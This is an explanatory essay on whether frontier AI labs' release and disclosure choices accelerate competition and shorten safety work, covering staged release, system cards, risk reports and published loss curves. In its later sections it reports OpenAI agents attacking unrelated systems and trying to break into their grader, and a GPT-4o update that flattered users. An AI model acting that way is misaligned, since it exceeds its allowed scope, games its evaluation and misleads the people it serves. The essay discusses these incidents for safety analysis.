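# Whether release and disclosure choices at frontier AI labs speed up competition and shorten safety work

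## What labs release and disclose, and how that could affect a race

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability yet reached. These labs compete for customers, researchers and investment, and they watch what the others release. A lab's choice to announce a model, sell access to it, document it or withhold it affects how much its rivals learn. Some researchers and lab executives think that releases and publicity make rivals hurry, which leaves less time to make the technology safe. Others think that openness restrains the race, or that no single lab's choices change its pace.

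The gaps between labs are small enough for a few weeks to matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### From training to downloadable weights

A lab first trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training then shapes how the model behaves with users.

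Internal use often starts before that work is over. Internal use here means a lab's own use of a model it has not released, including to build the next one. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that covers any model a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the lab's own infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. They prefer it because a lab may also use a publicly available model for safety-critical work. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about release, but they are right that internal use continues after launch.

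Internal use matters to a race because the models a lab runs for itself today shape what it can sell later, and how soon. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). More such models may follow. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. These are the expectations of a small group, so they are weak evidence of what labs will do.

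Before launch, a lab may give a model to an outside evaluator such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute. The evaluation window is the time the evaluator has with the model before release. Outside testing does not count as release. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's act on frontier models, likewise defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

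In a restricted release, only users the lab chooses, such as security firms, get the model, for a time or indefinitely. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use it. A lab can release the same model both ways at once. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has filters that block more requests, and Mythos 5 went only to invited users.

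In a staged release, a lab widens access to a model in steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) includes in its definition that the time between steps is for watching for misuse and studying possible harms. The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

A lab can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Once others have copies, the lab can no longer patch, limit or withdraw the model as it could when the model ran only on its own servers. For that reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends offering hosted access first and publishing weights only if the developer is then confident that the risk is minimal. But weights can leak during the hosted stage. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release.

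A lab may stop at any step, and few models go through all of them. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The documents that come with a model

A technical report is a lab's account of how it built a model and how well the model performs. A system card reports the model's safety tests, known risks and safeguards. The two serve different readers, though a lab can publish both together, as OpenAI (2023) did when it appended a system card to its technical report on GPT-4. Solaiman similarly distinguishes components that help outsiders analyse risk from components that help them replicate a model, and adds that the two groups overlap. Evaluation results and details of the training data help critics, but the training data also helps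 anyone who wants to copy the model.

A safety framework covers a company's conduct rather than one model. In it, a lab says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. A rival can't learn how to build a model from a framework, but it may learn when a competitor intends to slow down.

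The risk report is the newest kind of disclosure. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months instead of one per model. Each report gives an overall judgement of risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. It also covers models used only inside the company if their risks from misalignment or from automating research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic may redact details of its training methods, but it says it will disclose that each redaction exists. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review required before staff may use a new model.

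This fills part of a gap that Apollo Research's primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pointed out. The public hears about a released model's capabilities at launch or shortly after, but nobody outside the labs could tell whether they assessed their internal models in the same way. Part of the gap remains because the lab still chooses what to report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI in early 2026, Williams and Freund said they knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way, and they noted that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

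California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. The requirement covers release to a restricted group of users, because those users are third parties, but it doesn't cover purely internal use. For internal use, developers must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The act exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so the state receives information that rivals do not.

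### Four things a rival can learn

A release or a document can show rivals that a capability is possible, which makes investing in it less risky. It can also show that customers want the result, and reveal how the lab achieved it, including the data, the training method, and the approaches that failed. Finally, it can provide model outputs that a rival can use for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

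A lab can disclose one of these without the others more easily than arguments about "openness" suggest. From Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2, rivals learned that a better research assistant was possible, but little else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlighted Model 2's score on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, which was 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Rivals could not query Model 2, and it had no sales for them to observe. A lab can also disclose only a method, by publishing a training technique that it has tried only on small models. A lab's revenue figures are evidence of demand but don't show how its models were made.

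The usefulness of a model's outputs seems harder to separate from what they reveal about its capabilities, because anyone who has the outputs can also see what the model does. Outputs remain useful, though, after a capability is widely known. A lab that is a year behind learns nothing from a rival's model about what is possible, but it can still save a good deal of work by training on that model's answers. One interviewed researcher expected labs to hold back their largest models partly for this reason, and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

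The table sets out what a rival can learn from some common choices, leaving aside leaks and theft.

| Choice | That it is possible | How it was done | That customers want it | Outputs to distil from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, unannounced | No | No | No | No |
| Risk report on an internal model | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Restricted release with a system card | Yes | Little | In part | Only through the chosen users |
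| General release | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Technical report with training details | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | In part: the design, but not necessarily the data | In part | Yes, without limit |

Some disclosures don't fit neatly into these columns. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, discuss the share of its computing power that a lab gives to internal use. Outsiders could use that figure to judge how fast a lab is automating its own research. Rivals could take it as a sign that automated research is worthwhile, and Charnock and colleagues concede that competitors "may feel compelled to accelerate" in response. They propose giving detailed figures to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality, and giving the public either a summary or the details after a delay. A lab can therefore decide who receives information separately from what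 it discloses, and a good deal of safety information can reach a regulator or an outside evaluator without reaching a competitor.

### What "faster" and "shorter" mean

Competition speeds up when a rival spends, trains or launches earlier than it otherwise would have. The hardest part to establish is what the rival would have done otherwise. If one lab launches a model a week after another, the second lab almost certainly trained its model long before, so the first launch can have changed at most the launch date. Starting a training run early is a bigger response, and building a data centre is bigger still, but these take months or years to become visible, and by then many other things could explain them.

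"Less time for safety" is vaguer and can mean at least three things. The lab's staff or outside evaluators may have fewer days to test each model. The lab may launch with fewer of its safeguards finished. Or researchers may have fewer months or years to solve safety problems before dangerous capabilities arrive at any lab. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which coined the term "acceleration risk", used it for both falling safety standards and the earlier arrival of powerful AI. Separating these problems is useful because a single choice can reduce one and worsen another.

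Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January. If it launches in March, outside evaluators get ten days with the model and one of three planned safeguards is not ready. If it waits until September, they get sixty days and all three safeguards are ready. But for those six months, the chips that would have served customers run the lab's own research, with the new model doing much of the work. If, as a result, some lab reaches a dangerous capability 20 months from now rather than 24, waiting has added fifty days of testing and a finished safeguard but left everyone four fewer months for safety research.

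If the only change were that a March launch alarmed rivals so much that one of them got there in 18 months, waiting would be better on all three counts. The lab behaves the same way in both cases and publishes the same system card. Which choice is better depends on how strongly rivals react and how much the lab gains from keeping the model to itself, and outsiders can't see either.

### Three positions

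Some people favor holding back because they think releases, and the publicity around them, set off races. They say a lab that delays a model or keeps quiet about it gives safety work more time. Others favor openness. They say publishing risks, tests and safeguards lets outsiders catch mistakes and pushes other labs to match good practice, while telling rivals little they could not find out themselves. A third group says competition determines how fast labs move regardless of what any single lab does, so one lab's restraint mostly lets a less careful one take the lead.

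Few participants hold only one of these views. Anthropic gave the third as its reason for separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues for openness, because other companies can adopt published safety methods and published risk analyses improve public oversight. In the same essay, Amodei accepts the central worry of those who would hold back, writing that a leading company can push others harder towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

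The two sides of this debate are partly arguing about different things. People who want labs to hold back worry mostly about product launches, which show rivals what is possible and what sells, while people who favour openness mostly defend system cards and outside testing. A lab could publish its safety findings in full and still delay its product, and neither side would have much reason to object.

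The remaining disagreements are about facts. The camps disagree on whether rivals bring their plans forward after a release or would have moved anyway, and on whether withholding technical detail slows rivals, given that staff change jobs and other labs may find the same methods on their own. They also disagree on whether competition has cut testing time, where it has fallen, and on whether labs and defenders use the time gained by a restricted release. Openness helps only if outsiders can check what a lab publishes. If the third group is right that one lab's restraint changes little, only choices that bind every lab at once matter.

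## The case for holding back: releases and publicity set off races

People who want labs to hold back argue that a launch changes everyone else's plans. When a launch shows that customers want a product, boards and investors notice as well as researchers, and they decide how many chips a lab can buy and how many people it can hire. Investors who were waiting for signs of demand put money into the field, and that money stays there even if the lab that launched first later decides to be careful.

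The main example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a low-key "research preview". The launch showed rivals that a huge number of people wanted to talk to a language model. It revealed little about what the models could do, because ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's other customers already used widely. The launch still alarmed large technology companies, Google in particular, which suggests that they reacted more to proof of demand than to proof of capability. If so, a lab that wants to avoid a race should be more careful about releasing products than about publishing papers.

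The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this worry before ChatGPT existed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives. He thought that openness about safety measures and goals, by contrast, was plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations.

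A tight race is dangerous because safety methods often take extra time or reduce performance. A developer with a year's lead can use a method that takes six months and still win, but one with a three-month lead would lose unless its rival used the method too. If the race is close enough, no developer can win with any method that causes a delay, and Bostrom feared that competitors would then accept more existential risk to go faster.

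This only partly supports the modern argument. Bostrom called the analysis preliminary and judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial. The paper also came out five years before ChatGPT and deals with what developers share rather than what they sell. A product launch mainly reveals capabilities, the item on the list that Bostrom qualified with "possibly".

### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

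OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to commission forecasts about it before launching GPT-4 in March 2023. According to section 2.12 of the model's system card, the source of the term "acceleration risk", OpenAI recruited forecasters based on their measured records in forecasting competitions. They predicted how changes to the launch, including its timing, the communications strategy and the way OpenAI commercialised the model, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

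This was a good question because forecasters had to compare two launch plans and state in advance what they expected under each.

They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter communications strategy than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the further six months and gave no reason in the card. On publicity, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent deployments that keeping quiet has limited effect, particularly with "novel accessible capabilities". It did not name those deployments, but ChatGPT, which it had launched with little publicity four months earlier, fits the description.

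That lesson strengthens the case for delaying a release over releasing it quietly. If people can try a striking new capability, they will publicise it whatever the lab's press office does. A lab that wants to avoid attention therefore has to keep the product back, or at least limit who can use it.

The forecasts are still weak evidence. OpenAI published the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to slow rivals by half a year or by a week. It also left out how many forecasters took part, which indicators they used and what they predicted about commercialisation. Nobody can check the predictions about delay, because OpenAI launched without delaying. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental". The forecasters probably did give the advice, though, because a company has little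 reason to publish advice that it then doesn't take.

OpenAI also wrote that acceleration risk was one of the reasons it spent so long on safety work before the launch. OpenAI's standalone system card gives six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration, while the version appended to the GPT-4 technical report gives eight in an otherwise identical sentence. Both versions also state that OpenAI had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August, a little over seven months before the mid-March launch. A footnote in both adds that some safety work began earlier, which may explain the eight-month figure.

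More importantly, neither figure measures how much time OpenAI gave up. OpenAI needed some of those months to finish the model, and it used them to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, which also made it a better product. The card does not show how much of the wait, if any, OpenAI added out of concern about a race, and forum commenters who went through it in 2023 could not tell either.

The second study in the same section, an evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability, is discussed less often. OpenAI concluded that the model would most likely have its effect by raising demand for competing products in other countries, which is the same mechanism suggested by the ChatGPT example. OpenAI also listed many structural factors that can speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and the know-how that scientists carry from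 place to place. A lab can't do much about these by moving a launch date, so part of OpenAI's own analysis supports the view that one lab's restraint changes little.

A footnote to the section quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes a much more drastic form of holding back than the forecasters advised. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

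### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had already tried something close to what the forecasters recommended. In 2022, before ChatGPT launched, it held back an early version of its chatbot Claude. Amodei said on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave it too little time to build such systems safely, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic considered the race to be under way and felt free to join it. It released Claude in March 2023.

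Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months", but he thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

Anthropic almost certainly held the model back, since others had described the decision in print by 2023. The estimate of a few months is less certain. It comes from the company's chief executive, more than three years later, in an account that flatters the company. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

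The dates put some limits on the figure. If Anthropic would otherwise have launched in July 2022, its restraint delayed the start of the public race until the end of November, a gain of about four months. Waiting until March gained little more, because ChatGPT had already shown everyone what Claude would have. A lab that waits can delay the race only until its nearest rival launches, and Amodei said on the podcast that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were.

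Holding Claude back might also have gained nothing. Amodei's estimate assumes that Claude would have caused the same stir in 2022 that ChatGPT did, but Anthropic was a young company that few people outside the field had heard of. GPT-3.5 caused no such stir until OpenAI put it in a chat window that anyone could use. A Claude that only software developers could reach might have passed almost unnoticed. It is also unclear who used the extra time. Anthropic could study its own model, but labs that didn't know about the delay could hardly plan their safety work around it.

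Some forum writers suspect that word of Claude's abilities reached OpenAI's staff. One put the chance at about 30% that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This was speculation, offered as one hypothesis among many. Another commenter replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown restraint.

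The rumour is weak evidence of what happened, but if it were true, Anthropic would have hidden Claude from customers and investors while at least one rival knew what it could do. That would be the worst arrangement for anyone hoping to gain time. Any lab that shows an unreleased model to partners, investors or potential hires runs the same risk.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is also a poor guide to withholding a model now. Anthropic gave up sales and gained a model to study, whereas a lab that withholds a model like Model 2 can still use it in its own work.

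### Restraint as a signal to other labs

A delay could gain time and also give other labs less reason to cut corners, if they took it as evidence that a competitor would not do so. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an argument of this kind in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to keep its word. A competitor has reason to believe a lab's promise only when making or breaking it would hurt that lab.

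CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- A company ties its hands by committing itself in public, for example to testing its models.
- It sinks costs by paying from the start, as when it invests heavily in testing facilities.
- It takes on installment costs when the price falls in the future, as with continuing checks on its systems.
- It takes on reducible costs when it pays up front but can earn the money back, for example by building models that are easier to interpret.

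Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as an installment cost, because the company accepted the loss of future revenue. They saw the decision as an attempt to strengthen industry norms and an example of a company avoiding the hurry that ChatGPT seemed to cause. In comparison, they wrote, researchers interested in GPT-4's risks had received its system card well, but the card did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* (2023) summarised their paper as criticising the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have triggered.

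This is a persuasive account of why Anthropic's restraint was admirable, but it doesn't explain how the restraint could have influenced rivals when hardly anyone noticed it at the time. Even in February 2026, NDTV presented the story as something Amodei had "revealed", although he said in the same interview that it was public and well documented.

The two benefits of holding back also conflict, because a lab must keep quiet about what it has in order to gain time, but it can't send a signal without telling people. A lab that announces it is withholding a powerful chatbot tells its rivals that one is possible, and may also advertise itself. It can avoid this by staying quiet until someone else has launched, but by then the signal is too late to affect that round of the race.

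Even when a lab visibly delays a model, outsiders can't easily tell why. The lab may fear a race, the model may be unreliable, or the lab may lack the chips to serve customers. The delay hurts the lab in all three cases, but it reflects the lab's intentions only in the first.

Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI from 2021 until late 2023, according to Fortune (2024), so she was publicly criticising a launch by a company she helped to oversee. In an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism summarised, Altman reprimanded her and said that the paper put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Weeks later, she and other directors dismissed Altman. He soon returned, and Toner left the board.

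This suggests that people inside a lab can suffer for praising a rival's restraint, which makes labs less likely to learn about one another's restraint from the people who know most about it. None of this bears on whether the paper was right about Claude.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

For a while after 2022, Anthropic seemed to be following a policy of restraint. Claude 2, released in 2023, could take in longer documents than most other available models but was clearly weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3, claimed that it outperformed competing models, and said that frequent updates would follow. Some people in the AI safety community accused the company of breaking a promise.

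The critics say that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. One commenter, who had discussed the company's plans at length before September 2023, recalled that Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only its second-best. It would raise the level of what it sold only after another company had done so. A lab with that policy could study the strongest models without giving rivals a new reason to hurry, which appealed to people worried about races. The critics considered the Claude 3 announcement misleading because either the model did not beat its peers and the marketing was false, or it did and Anthropic had abandoned the policy.

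Anthropic's defenders answer that it never made such a commitment. They say people built a firm expectation on a few conversations with Amodei and an offhand line in a blog post, then blamed the company for not correcting it. The critics reply that the impression came from many sources over several years, and that the written fragments were only what people could find when they looked later.

Anthropic reportedly told investors it hoped to get so far ahead that competitors could not catch up, and critics took this as proof that the company had meant to race all along. One defender replied that a lab can be far ahead without releasing its best model. A rival thinking of spending $10 billion on a competing model might give up if it knew the leader could cut prices or release something better it had held back. Whether or not Anthropic ever reasoned this way, deterring rivals could be another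 commercial motive for holding back a model, and from outside it would look just like restraint.

The critics' evidence makes it likely that a good number of people left private conversations believing that Anthropic would not lead on capabilities. It doesn't establish that Anthropic promised this, since it rests on recollection and paraphrases of what the company's leaders said. Whether there was a private promise hardly matters for competitors. In CSET's terms, Anthropic had not tied its hands, because it had made no public commitment that would have hurt the company to break, and a rival deciding how fast to move in 2023 would have been unwise to rely on an impression. Even one of the company's defenders thought it would be nice if Anthropic stated its position, but didn't blame it for staying silent because people had responded so harshly to what it did publish.

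## The case for openness: disclosure improves safety more than it speeds rivals

Anthropic did not disclose its plans, so investors, critics and rivals had to guess. People who favour openness think such guessing is more dangerous than most of what a rival could learn from disclosure. They argue that governments, researchers and the public can respond in time only if they know what models can do. They also argue that gradual release lets people adapt to AI and find faults that laboratory tests miss, and that publishing safety practices pressures other labs to match them.

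Any one of these arguments can fail while the others hold. For example, a government can act on test results for a model that isn't on sale. Gradual release, however, puts a product on the market, which has the effects on rivals that people who favor holding back fear most.

### Knowing what models can do

In a 2023 forum post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for sharing knowledge of models' capabilities. He had helped start ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR, and he wrote the post at the team's request but gave only his own views. He wanted the team to publish its test tasks, its results and its observations of what models did well and badly. The team worked mainly with agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal in steps. Christiano was willing for the team to publish even small improvements to an agent's design if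 it could not easily separate them from the results.

Christiano acknowledged that such information might attract investment and help people build better agents, but he thought this was roughly neutral for safety and perhaps good. An agent works through steps that a person can read, so he preferred a weaker model inside a well-understood agent to a stronger model that reached the same results in ways nobody could follow. He also worried that if companies spent billions on larger models and very little on agents, cheap improvements to agents would accumulate, and someone would later make them all in a rush. Making them early would slow later progress by leaving fewer to make.

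He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a later day was worth more than a day now, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. For technical work he guessed that it was worth about twice as much, and for policy more than that. Measured in today's days, the net effect of speeding up by one day is:

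(days given back × value of a later day) − 1

If half a day is regained later and later days are worth twice as much, the net effect is zero. If later days are worth four times as much, the world gains the equivalent of one day. If no time is regained, the world loses a day, however valuable later days are. The result therefore depends heavily on how much time is regained, and Christiano offered only a judgement about that.

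Christiano was more confident about the benefits. A lab that underestimates its models will spend too little on protecting them, since the security it needs depends on what a thief could do with the weights. Even a careful lab can go wrong if it assumes, for example, that a model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities, and unless a disaster comes first, someone has to give them that evidence. He thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

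Christiano argued that people who build language models already had a good sense of what the models could do. The labs were also pushing hard enough in 2023 to run short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would not speed them up much. Officials and scientists in other fields knew much less, so the same publication would change their views more. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the costs.

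The weak point in this comparison is that investors are outsiders too. A test result that alarms ministers may also attract investors, and if ChatGPT set off a race, it did so largely by showing people outside the labs that there was a market. Christiano accepted that most of the acceleration would come through interest and investment. He expected diminishing returns to keep it small, but did not measure them.

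Christiano's optimism about agents has proved less accurate. One commenter objected that labs would soon train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to audit. Christiano replied that such training would improve performance marginally at most, but the improvement was large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

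This weakens only part of the case. Another commenter pointed out, and Christiano agreed, that someone who doubts that better agents are safer can still want the test results published.

One commenter also worried that labs would compete for the top score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. The team replied that it had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task, which made it hard to rank the models. A government that wants to know whether any model can copy itself to a new server doesn't need to know which company's model scored highest.

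Hiding details is harder than it looks, though. METR assessed in October 2026 how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company let it publish very little of the data. In November the forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reworked a METR graph of the company's models. Two of the unnamed models shared dates with public ones, so dprkay inferred that each pair came from the same pretrained model and estimated that the models in each pair were about three weeks of progress apart. That may be wrong, but a rival with its own data could probably make better guesses. Those guesses would tell it something about the size of Anthropic's lead but not how to catch up.

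The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident gives better evidence that shared knowledge changes what labs do. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. METR published an investigation in August 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident was one of two things that had convinced him labs must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them, and he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's.

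Public knowledge of one lab's failure thus seems to have affected a rival's policy within weeks. The evidence is Amodei's own account, in which he also gave another reason, that AI had begun to advance much faster. Anthropic had also had similar but less severe incidents. But Amodei probably could not have cited OpenAI's failure if OpenAI and METR had kept it private.

### Learning from gradual release

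OpenAI calls its policy of releasing successively stronger models "iterative deployment". In a February 2023 essay on planning for artificial general intelligence, the company argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. It added that the policy might stop making sense if releases did too much harm, for example by accelerating an unsafe race.

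By March 2025 the company was more confident. In a statement on safety and alignment, it said it had treated GPT-2 with so much caution because it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

The following month, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Results had looked good in the company's own tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

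Release exposed a fault that OpenAI had missed, as the argument predicts. But this fault was easy to see, and OpenAI could reverse it. If a released model helped someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI would not have the same chance to correct its mistake. Serious faults can also be found without general release. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were working on a graded task rather than serving customers.

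People also learn more from a release when the model closely resembles the ones they are worried about. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, let alone deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to understand such behavior would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models. If he is right, the public learned about the everyday faults of chatbots from the first years of iterative deployment, but researchers learned much less about how to control a powerful system.

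Gradual release doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous before anyone outside the lab can use it. To address this, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed requiring labs to make a model public before they use it for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this would create perverse incentives. The rule could, for instance, give labs a reason to rush a new model to the public so that they can use it in their own research.

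OpenAI's emphasis has moved to an earlier stage, training. In December 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that the right approach was "to not train things that we cannot control". The company can still release models in steps under that rule, but it needs a way to decide, before release, which ones it should not have built.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that when one company shows a responsible safety practice is possible, competition will push others to adopt it. He calls this a "race to the top", and he denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

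Amodei's main example, in the November 2026 essay, is hiring. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

This is plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers and a refusal reaches managers who can act on it. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and no company that changed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so the other company may get a false impression of what researchers care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

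The history of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account up to a point. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But over the same months, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit, and 16 companies promised to write frameworks at a second summit in Seoul. Some of them might have done so even if no job candidate had ever turned them down. Embedded evaluators raise the same difficulty. Anthropic committed itself to them first, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, then advocated similar steps across the industry. Governments can more easily ask companies to adopt a practice that one of them already follows, and this may matter more than hiring.

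Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to start a race to the top on safety, and that it draws other labs into both races. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are nearly good enough might accept that trade-off. Mowshowitz thinks they are "woefully inadequate", so he expects the labs to reach a dangerous point sooner, with precautions that won't save them.

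He also draws on a concession in one of Amodei's footnotes, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If that is right, a lab could publish good practices from second place and speed up the field less. Neither estimates how much influence the lab would lose. It would probably lose some, since many researchers want to work on the best models, and rivals can more easily dismiss a candidate who turns them down for a lab that is behind.

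Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading. His objection does little to weaken the case for publishing safety practices, because a lab can publish a better way to test models without having the strongest one.

### Two labs publish their loss curves

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of one disclosure prompting another. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model reads a passage and, before each new fragment, assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Its loss over N fragments is the average

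L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so the two numbers carry the same information, and lower is better for both.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment of code a probability of about 37%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47% by the same conversion, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

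He wanted labs to use the measure to set common limits on how capable their models may become before monitoring catches up. He acknowledged a drawback of publishing, writing that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". But he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and he linked the word "shared" to Amodei's September essay.

Outsiders analysed the figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR of the 13 models in the record, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Christiano wanted the public to have this kind of warning, and nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated the change a week earlier.

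Cotra hoped that other companies would follow. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic by name to do so (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Four days later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan said that labs rarely share such data and described the post as a response in kind.

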